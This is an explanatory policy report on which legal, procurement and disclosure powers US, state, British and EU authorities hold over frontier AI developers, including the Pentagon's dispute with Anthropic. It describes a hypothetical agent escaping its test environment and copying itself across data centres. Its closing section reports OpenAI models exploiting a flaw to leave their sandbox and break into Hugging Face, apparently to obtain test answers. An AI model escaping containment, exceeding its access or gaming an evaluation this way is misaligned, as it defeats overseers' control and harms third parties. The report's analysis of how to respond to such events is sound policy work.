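The Defense Production Act of 1950 is mainly a law for getting companies to produce things, though it sounds like the obvious law for an AI emergency. Title I lets the president make a company accept federal contracts and fill them before other customers' orders. Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), recent presidents have used the Act for vaccines, minerals and energy, among other things.

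The government has used the Defense Production Act once to get information from AI developers. An October 2023 order by President Biden relied on the Act to make them report large training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In February 2026, during the dispute over military uses of Claude, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly threatened to use the Act to force Anthropic to supply its model on the Pentagon's terms, which is nearly the opposite of stopping it.

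Title I also covers the allocation of materials, services and facilities. On a creative reading, the president might use it to slow training by directing scarce AI chips to defence work, leaving a developer with too few to continue. But to ration a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the military could not otherwise get what it needs without causing appreciable hardship. A president who had enough chips for defence and only wanted to stop a training run would have trouble making those findings honestly.

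The original Act included a power to requisition property, which would have been more useful for closing a data centre. Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The president can't simply claim the same power. During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) because no statute authorized the seizure.

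Even the remaining Defense Production Act powers keep expiring. They lapsed in October and November 2025, and a defence act then extended them to September 30, 2026. A stopgap law signed on September 2 keeps the government funded until December 11, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. An August draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included a section extending the Act, alongside other sections that ran until December 11. The powers were thus probably still in force at the start of December, with about a week left.

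A House bill would renew the Defense Production Act's powers until 2031 but allow the use of Title I only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April. The limit would make the Act harder to misuse against a developer, although presidents can declare national emergencies quite freely.

### Emergency economic powers

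The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president block transactions involving foreign countries or their nationals after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. Harvard Law Review notes that sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so the government would not have to prove that answering a prompt counts as an export, as it would under export control.

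But Congress exempted "informational materials", such as books, films and news, from the Act. In 2020 two federal judges blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok, partly because its users were sharing material covered by that exemption. A model's answers are mostly text and code, so a developer could make a similar argument, as Legion did in its complaint. The government might reply that working attack code is a tool, not a publication. No court has decided this question for AI.

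The Act is an even poorer fit for training or internal use. If an American company trains a dangerous model in Texas and gives no one outside the company access, there is no foreign customer to cut off. Officials could try citing the company's foreign shareholders, but they would still need to show that the threat came largely from abroad.

Section 706 of the Communications Act, an old law, covers infrastructure inside the country. It lets the president close facilities for wire communication if he proclaims a war or a threat of war. He might be able to use this power to disconnect a data centre from the internet, but no president has done so, and an accident at an American laboratory is very unlikely to count as a war or a threat of war.

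### Proposals for a power to halt models

None of these federal laws gives an official clear authority to stop a dangerous model altogether. A few days before Lutnick's letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if third-party assessment showed that its risks were unacceptable. Rozenshtein quotes him as also wanting protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said the government should have this power under a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

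The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go further by forbidding developers to release an advanced model without taking part in an Energy Department testing programme. Violators would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. This would reduce the need for recalls, but it would also create the kind of mandatory approval the White House has rejected, and might slow safe releases along with dangerous ones.

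Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could act without Congress by using 0Y521, the export list's temporary category for newly important technologies. Under it, BIS could publish the technical features that make a model subject to control, so that every developer would know them in advance. That would address much of the complaint about favouritism, but BIS would still need a convincing answer on remote access, and the rule would still apply only to foreigners.

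Aviation law shows how Congress might combine speed with a check on officials. The Federal Aviation Administration can suspend an airline's or a pilot's certificate immediately if it believes safety requires it. The airline or pilot then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether an emergency exists, and the board must decide within five days. Under a similar rule for AI, Commerce would have had to show its evidence about Fable 5 to an independent body by about June 19.

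Such a law would also have to say whether it covered training and internal use. Amodei's phrase refers to deployment, which usually means release to customers. A model that helped its developer's staff break into other companies' computers could do a lot of harm before its release.

### What California could order

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, provides only for fines. To stop a model, the state's attorney general would have to sue under older laws against unlawful or unfair business practices, or against public nuisances, which are conditions that harm the community at large. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order before a full hearing. The other side normally gets notice by 10 a.m. on the previous court day, but a judge can shorten or waive that notice in exceptional circumstances.

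A court order has a large advantage over an export letter because it binds the company itself. A judge in San Francisco could order a developer based there to stop serving a model to Americans as well as foreigners, stop running it internally and pause its training, even if the servers were in Texas. A developer that disobeyed would be in contempt of court. However, the developer could argue that the order censored lawful speech or controlled too much commerce in other states, so a judge would be more likely to grant a narrow order for a few days than an open-ended ban.

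The attorney general would also need evidence that a judge could examine. Lutnick acted on a report the public had not seen. A state lawyer would need a sworn statement explaining what the model could do and why the harm was imminent. The people who knew this might all work for the developer or the federal government.

California's governor can act without going to court first. Under the California Emergency Services Act, the governor can proclaim a state of emergency when people or property are in extreme peril, and the Act lists cyberterrorism as a possible cause. The governor can then issue orders with the force of law, use the state's full police power in the affected area and commandeer private property if the state pays for it. Governor Gavin Newsom used the Act to order Californians to stay at home in March 2020.

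California's emergency powers would allow its governor to close a data centre or cut its connections, which the president might have no statutory authority to do in peacetime. These powers work best against data centres in California. A developer that served its model from Virginia could keep the servers running there until a court or a Virginia official intervened, although its Californian executives might not want to risk prosecution.

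SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made such orders easier to carry out by requiring developers to be able to shut down a model completely. SB 53 has no such requirement, so an official could order a shutdown and discover that the developer doesn't know where every copy is running.

### The European power to withdraw a model

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model on the European market. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it as heavily as for refusing an evaluation. The Commission could not have used these powers against Fable 5 in June, because its enforcement powers began only in August 2026.

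The European Commission's procedure suits a persistent problem better than an emergency. The Commission can demand safety measures for a model if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a risk to the EU as a whole. It may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and it normally has to allow at least ten working days for a response. It can skip the wait in urgent cases, but it would still have to establish the facts.

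A withdrawal would bind the developer only in the European market, but it could have wider effects. Fable 5 became unavailable everywhere because Anthropic could not separate users by nationality. Separating them by country is easier, since a company can block European internet addresses and payment cards. Even so, some developers might prefer to fix the problem for everyone.

### An agent spreading from a Californian data centre

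Suppose a developer in San Francisco is running an AI agent at a data centre in Santa Clara. The agent has broken out of its test environment and is copying itself to computers it was not meant to use. By the time anyone notices, there are copies in several American states and on a rented server in Germany. The developer suspects a false alarm and doesn't want to interrupt its other work.

| Who | What they could do in the first day | What would limit them |
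|---|---|---|
| Data-centre operator | Cut off the developer's machines under its contract | It may not know which machines matter |
| Governor of California | Proclaim an emergency and order the site closed or disconnected | The order can be physically enforced only in California |
| California's attorney general | Get a court order making the developer shut down the agent wherever it runs it | A judge needs evidence, and the copies may be outside the developer's control |
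| FBI and Justice Department | Get warrants to seize servers and delete copies from infected computers across the country | They need evidence of a crime and a way to recognize the copies |
| Commerce Department | Forbid the developer to give foreigners access | The agent will not obey an export letter |
| German police | Seize the rented server under German law | They may first need a request and technical details from the United States |
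| European Commission | Begin asking the developer for information | It cannot seize a server or shut down one in California |

California could stop the original copy of a model about as quickly as the federal government could, if someone warned the governor. SB 53 may help because it requires developers to tell an authority within 24 hours about an incident that creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a developer that thinks the alarm is false might not report anything, and even a report made within 24 hours could come too late if the software spreads in minutes.

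The copies are much harder for a state to reach. A California warrant generally wouldn't cover a computer in Ohio. Federal judges, however, can authorize remote searches when hackers have damaged computers in five or more federal court districts. In April 2021, after attacks on Microsoft's email software, the FBI deleted malicious code from hundreds of computers across the United States with a court's permission. It could try the same approach against copies of a model, though an AI agent might be better than ordinary malicious code at hiding or moving.

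A warrant also requires evidence of a crime, and the main federal hacking offences require a person who acted intentionally. If no one meant the agent to escape, there might be no such person. In the first few hours, investigators could hardly rule out that someone had directed it, so a judge would probably sign the warrant. The legal basis would become more doubtful as the facts became clearer and the FBI asked for further warrants.

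American officials would have to ask for help with the German server. The United States and Germany both belong to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which requires each country to keep a contact point open around the clock for urgent requests. California has no comparable channel. Its officials could call the German police, who would probably want to hear from the FBI before seizing a company's equipment.

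## Government purchasing as leverage over developers

Governments can also influence developers by buying from them. They can require safety tests, protection for model weights or prompt reporting of incidents in their contracts, usually without a new law. A company can refuse these terms, but it then loses the sale.

Sellers sometimes apply a big customer's terms to everything they make. In 1993 President Clinton told federal agencies to buy computers that met the new Energy Star standard for saving power. The federal government was the world's largest computer buyer, and manufacturers found it easier to change whole product lines than to build a special version for one customer.

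A contract term on how a developer trains its models or guards the weights could spread in the same way, but a term on how customers may use a model spreads less because the developer can offer a separate version. For example, Anthropic supplies national security agencies with Claude Gov, whose usage policy allows some offensive cyber operations and intelligence work that its commercial policy doesn't.

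Federal buyers already set demanding security terms. Before Anthropic could handle the Pentagon's most sensitive unclassified data, it had to obtain the highest level of federal cloud certification, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Classified work also required a facility clearance, which took 18 months.

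Other federal purchasing terms have less to do with catastrophic risk. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to require truthful and ideologically neutral answers from the language models they buy. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's purchasing, proposed a standard clause that would let agencies use AI products for any lawful purpose. A Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, mentioned in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, is closer to a safety measure.

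### What the contracts are worth to developers

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $14 billion by February 2026, so the agreement could supply at most 0.7% of it. Google's parent company had more than $400 billion in revenue in 2025, and $200 million is about 0.05% of that. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their products to federal agencies for $1.

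A buyer paying $1 has little money to withhold, but developers presumably wanted larger contracts later, and a product that the Pentagon trusts is easier to sell to a bank. Defence work also gives developers access to classified networks. According to National Law Review, Anthropic was the first frontier developer to deploy models on them.

The leverage also depends on how easily each side can replace the other. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers. Anthropic had many other customers and investors. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026. That is roughly 400 times the ceiling on its Pentagon agreement.

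### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon had used Claude Gov since March 2025 under a policy that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Pentagon wanted Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to accept a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law was not written for the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible.

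In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. On February 24 he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a federal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. Alternatively, he might treat the company as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits.

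Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, before the deadline passed, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this ban would have forced a cloud provider with a Pentagon contract to stop selling Anthropic computing power.

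The formal designations, dated March 3, were narrower. Hegseth used 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713 to exclude Anthropic's products from defence systems and from contractors' work on those systems. Negotiations continued, and on March 4 Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

The designations put far more money at risk than the original agreement was worth. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told the court that, by its own estimate, it could lose several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. The size of a contract can be a poor guide to the government's leverage, because the Pentagon could also affect Anthropic's sales to thousands of other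 companies.

### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic had to bring two lawsuits because challenges under section 4713 go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
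| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Set aside on August 27, 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on September 25, 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that section 3252 was aimed at covert sabotage, and that a company openly insisting on contract terms was not an adversary. The government first claimed that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a military operation, but dropped that claim after Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government then argued that Anthropic might poison a future update, and Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same.

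Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. Its own rules call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the four-page assessment came from Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier. Its lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for his wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

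The D.C. Circuit read section 4713 much more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that "manipulate" can mean to arrange, operate or control, even without a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so it controls what the product does. Katsas accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but wrote that the statute depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

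Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that Congress meant deceptive, subversive acts. On the majority's reading, she warned, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable is a risk. CCIA, a technology trade group, quotes her at length and shares her concern in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

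Henderson's reading seems stronger. If "manipulate" covers any deliberate control over a product, Congress had little reason to mention malice. Kevin Frazier, who elsewhere argues for exclusive federal authority over frontier AI, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary (*Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, 2026). The majority's best textual point is that section 4713 refers to "any person", so Congress evidently wanted to cover more than foreign enemies. But that could mean American saboteurs, so the phrase doesn't show that Congress meant to include honest suppliers.

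Under the majority's interpretation, the secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available. However, the judges let Hegseth make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses one by one, so these limits may not restrain a determined official much.

The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that it was retaliating for speech, while the D.C. Circuit attributed the action to a dispute over a contract term and found no causal link to Anthropic's advocacy. The majority noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating after Amodei published his views on AI safety. Lin thought the continuing talks supported a finding of retaliation, because officials seemed willing to make a deal once they had punished the company publicly.

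### Where the case stands

The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. The appeals ruling does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. But contractors don't know whether the Pentagon's restriction covers, for example, an accounting tool that runs on Claude, and National Law Review expects some to drop Anthropic altogether.

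On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same panel or before all its active judges. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, and as of that date the court had not announced a decision on the request.

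Michael still called Anthropic a supply-chain risk on television on November 20. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company forbids using its software for battlefield management and weapons development. The prohibitions he described are considerably broader than the two restrictions in the court record.

### How a buyer can weaken safeguards

The Pentagon used its leverage to press Anthropic to remove restrictions, and Anthropic gave up most of them before the dispute became public. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Hegseth's break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge because Anthropic competes with OpenAI.

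The Pentagon had a legitimate concern. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a pro-administration think tank, argues that a military cannot rely on a supplier that reserves control over lawful operations (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). A commander who needs an answer during an attack can't wait for a company's permission. But this is mainly a reason to buy from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

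Switching suppliers would not by itself have removed Claude from products that other contractors sell to the Pentagon. The government raised this problem in court. Lin replied that Michael's assessment hadn't mentioned it and that ordinary purchasing rules already give officials some control over subcontractors.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also affect safeguards unrelated to weapons or surveillance. The majority relied partly on occasions when Claude had refused government requests. In one case, the commercial version rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Filters against biological weapons can easily block legitimate questions about dangerous germs. If an official can treat such refusals as evidence of a supply-chain risk, a developer has a reason to weaken its filters.

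Seventeen former national security officials made a similar argument when they asked the court to rehear the case, writing that no company can promise to develop its products safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The danger is real, but so far there is little evidence that other developers have removed safeguards because of the ruling.

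Anthropic did not give in. It could afford to lose the contract, and the government still wanted its technology. The National Security Agency began using Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring, even though the Pentagon had called the company a threat. A smaller developer that depended on defence contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

### What a state may demand as a buyer

States buy software for schools, hospitals, police forces and benefit offices, though they can't offer a developer access to classified networks. States have more legal freedom as buyers than as regulators because, under the market-participant doctrine, the dormant Commerce Clause doesn't apply when a state buys or sells goods like a private business. In *Reeves v. Stake* (1980), the Supreme Court let South Dakota reserve cement from its state-owned plant for its own residents during a shortage.

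This freedom covers only the state's own deal. Alaska sold timber from state land on condition that buyers process it in Alaska before exporting it. In *South-Central Timber v. Wunnicke* (1984), four justices concluded that Alaska was a participant in the timber market but was trying to regulate the separate market for processing. A state can probably set safety terms for a model that it buys. Its legal case would be weaker if it required the developer to impose the same terms on every other customer.

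The doctrine also doesn't protect a state from preemption when the state uses its purchasing to regulate. Wisconsin refused to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law, and the Supreme Court struck down the policy in 1986 because the state was adding its own punishment to federal enforcement. But in 1993 the Court allowed a Massachusetts agency to require a labour agreement for the cleanup of Boston Harbor, because the agency wanted its own project finished on time and wasn't trying to change how contractors behaved elsewhere.

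*Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) applied the same reasoning to foreign policy. Under a Massachusetts law, a company that did business with Burma could normally win a state contract only if every rival bid was more than 10% higher. Three months after the state passed that law, Congress adopted sanctions that barred some new American investment in Burma but left existing business alone. Massachusetts was therefore penalizing companies for conduct that Congress had chosen to allow. The Court also rejected the argument that a state could avoid preemption by spending money instead of regulating.

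These cases give a rough guide to what a state could require of an AI supplier:

| Term in a state contract | Probable legal position |
|---|---|
| Test results for the model the state is buying | Lawful, because they concern the product |
| Notice of security breaches and serious failures | Lawful, for the same reason |
| A ban on suppliers that have broken the state's own AI law | Probably lawful while that law remains valid |
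| A ban on suppliers that sell to China under a federal licence | Probably preempted, as in *Crosby* |
| A ban on suppliers that accept the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" clause | Probably unlawful, because it punishes companies for federal work |

### What states have done with their buying power

On March 30, 2026, less than four weeks after the Pentagon designated Anthropic, Governor Newsom signed an order on California's AI purchasing. It gave state agencies 120 days to propose certifications in which suppliers would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. It also directed the state's chief information security officer to review federal supply-chain designations independently. If he considers one improper, state departments can keep buying from the company.

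The second part directly protects a supplier from a change in federal policy. It looks legally safe because Section 4713 governs federal purchasing, not what California buys for its own offices. A state university doing research for the Pentagon would still have to keep Claude out of that work. The certifications do less for frontier safety because they mostly cover misuse and discrimination, and a developer could satisfy them without testing whether a model can help build a weapon.

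Other states have used purchasing rules to exclude particular products. Texas, New York and Virginia banned the Chinese developer DeepSeek's app from government devices in early 2025. These bans are easier to defend than the Burma law because the states were protecting their own data, although they too single out a foreign company.

States have less money to offer than the Pentagon. California State University, the largest public university system in the country, agreed in 2025 to pay OpenAI about $17 million over 18 months for ChatGPT, or roughly $11 million a year. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement is worth as much as $100 million a year. Both sums are small compared with a frontier developer's revenue, so the difference may matter less than it appears.

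States and cities can increase their influence by asking suppliers for the same things. The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly local governments that San José organized, publishes standard contract terms and a form on which suppliers describe how their AI systems work. A developer can fill out the form once for hundreds of customers. Adding a few questions about dangerous-capability tests would take buyers almost no effort, though someone would need the expertise to evaluate the answers. Federal proposals to override state AI laws have tended to exempt state purchasing, so contract terms are in some ways a safer choice than regulation.

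### British and European buyers

Britain's Procurement Act, in force since February 2025, lets ministers put a supplier that threatens national security on a debarment list. A British minister can therefore do something similar to what Hegseth did, at least for British contracts. The government has also signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI on using AI in public services. These are voluntary, but a later contract could give UK AISI a right to test the supplier's model before each major update, though the developer could decline the contract.

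Public buyers in the EU spend around €2 trillion a year, far more than any US state. But that spending is split among more than 250,000 authorities, few of which have staff who can judge a frontier model's safety tests. The Commission has supported template clauses for AI contracts, but authorities don't have to use them. EU purchasing law also requires contract conditions to relate to what the authority is buying, so a ministry can ask for evidence about the model it will use but can't dictate a developer's general company policy through the contract.

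Europe needs this leverage less than Britain does, because the Commission can already demand information and fine developers under the AI Act. Contract terms could still help with matters the Act leaves vague, such as how quickly a supplier must warn a hospital about a newly discovered flaw.

### Ordinary contracts and defence work

Any large public buyer can ask for tests, security measures and incident reports. If federal agencies stopped asking, US states, Britain and European governments could put equivalent terms in their own contracts. A developer would be less likely to accept those terms from any one of them, and it could limit the extra precautions to the customers that demanded them.

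Only the US government can admit a developer to American classified networks or exclude it from the work of American defence contractors. Other national governments have their own defence markets. France's armed forces buy AI from Mistral, which gives the French government considerable influence over that company but little over a developer in California. No US state has a comparable market. California could require safety tests for the version of Claude that its benefits office uses, but it couldn't set terms for the model that the Pentagon uses to help choose targets.

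## Disclosure, incident reports and audits under state and foreign law

A government that sets safety terms in a contract can be sure of them only for the model it buys. A disclosure law covers every frontier model a developer offers in the state. It also benefits people elsewhere, because once OpenAI posts its safety plan online, as California requires, a hospital in Ohio or a regulator in Canberra can read it. To require this, California needs only legal authority over the company, which doing business in a state usually creates. New York's law covers any frontier model that operates even partly in New York, so it binds Californian developers with customers in Manhattan.

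Governor Newsom had this wider effect in mind when he signed SB 53 in September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he presented it as a blueprint for AI policy outside California while the country lacked a comprehensive federal framework. New York and Illinois copied much of it, but a bill in Utah failed.

Confidential reports help fewer people. A developer reports a serious incident to one state office, and the public can't get the report through a records request. California officials may pass such reports to the state's legislature, governor and other agencies, and to the federal government, but the list doesn't include other states or foreign governments. New York's office may share the reports it receives with "other governmental entities", which is broad enough to include California and perhaps Australia. In both cases, another government learns of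 the incident only if state officials choose to share the report.

### What the laws require

The three state laws share core provisions from California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). They apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most duties fall on large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for dangerous capabilities, reduces the risks, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

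The laws cover even models that customers never see. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of a model. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that one incident will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

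California and New York require nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical, but New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. The states differ more on incidents, audits and penalties.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU rules for general-purpose models |
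|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| What they publish | Safety framework; report on each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training content; some safety summaries under a voluntary code |
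| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same | No separate 24-hour rule |
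| Outside audit | No | No | Every year | No general audit; the code often calls for outside evaluators |
| Redactions | For trade secrets, security and public safety, with an explanation | Same | Same | Commission must protect trade secrets |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

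The European rules rely more on confidential documents. A developer must keep technical documentation ready for the Commission's AI Office, and if its model poses systemic risk, it must also test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. Signatories also send the AI Office much fuller safety documents than they have to publish. The Commission may therefore know more about a model than California's government does, although outside researchers learn more from the Californian disclosures.

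The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds a kind of registration by forbidding large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which they must renew at least every two years. A private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. A developer that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day. The office can also write further reporting rules without new legislation, which could help it keep up with the technology.

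Law firms already treat the state laws as a substitute for a federal one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national compliance standard, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. That description fits the published documents, because a developer is unlikely to write a different safety plan for each state, but it fits incident reports less well. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes that New York's 72-hour deadline is a marked departure from California's 15 days. A developer could meet every deadline by preparing one report within 72 hours, but each state office would still see only what the developer sent it.

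California and New York require every frontier developer to report critical incidents, but their main penalties apply only to large developers. A well-funded start-up that trained a frontier model before it had $500 million in revenue could fail to report an incident and owe nothing under those provisions.

### How state reporting could pass to Washington

All three laws let state officials designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent to the state's incident rules if it is at least as strict. A developer that follows the federal rule then satisfies the state one.

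California's version could leave the state uninformed, because the federal rule doesn't have to require reports to California. New York requires developers that use this route to send its office a copy of every report when they send it to federal authorities. If a later president stopped reading the reports, New York would still have them. California would have to notice that the federal rule no longer met the standard and revoke the rule's designation.

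SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A secrecy clause in a Pentagon contract might therefore excuse a developer from reporting an incident to California. The word "strictly" suggests that a vague confidentiality promise wouldn't be enough, but the exception still lets the federal government limit a state safeguard through its contracts, without new legislation from Congress.

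### Who checks what developers write

Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, the developer writes its own framework, assesses its own models and reports on its own compliance. Earlier drafts of the RAISE Act included outside audits, but the final law omits them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) therefore treats Illinois's annual audit requirement as a shift from transparency to verification.

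The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the rules for the audit. The auditor must have experience with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

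The audit tests whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework, not whether the model is safe. A developer that promises very little and keeps its promise can get a clean report. Still, an auditor with access to internal records could discover that a company skipped a test it claimed to have run, which a state official could not learn from the company's website.

Good audits also need competent auditors, and in 2026 California legislated on them in SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 originally proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and that certified developers get some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405, as the Assembly passed it in 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report their misconduct. In those forms, neither bill required frontier developers to be audited. The bills could complement the Illinois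 law, since a developer looking for an auditor in 2028 might prefer one that California had already vetted. But offering legal protection for certification is risky, because certifiers competing for developers' business may be tempted to go easy on them.

The federal alternative is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. In Illinois, by contrast, the attorney general can seek a fine from a company that skips its audit.

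State law may still give the accord some force. California's SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. A company that falsely told the public it had appointed the auditor it promised in the accord could face a penalty under that law.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, a closed test environment whose only route out was an internal service that fetched software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's research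 network and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to their test.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack without knowing who was responsible. It published an account on July 16 describing more than 17,000 automated actions. OpenAI dates its own discovery to July 20 in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and it told the public the next day.

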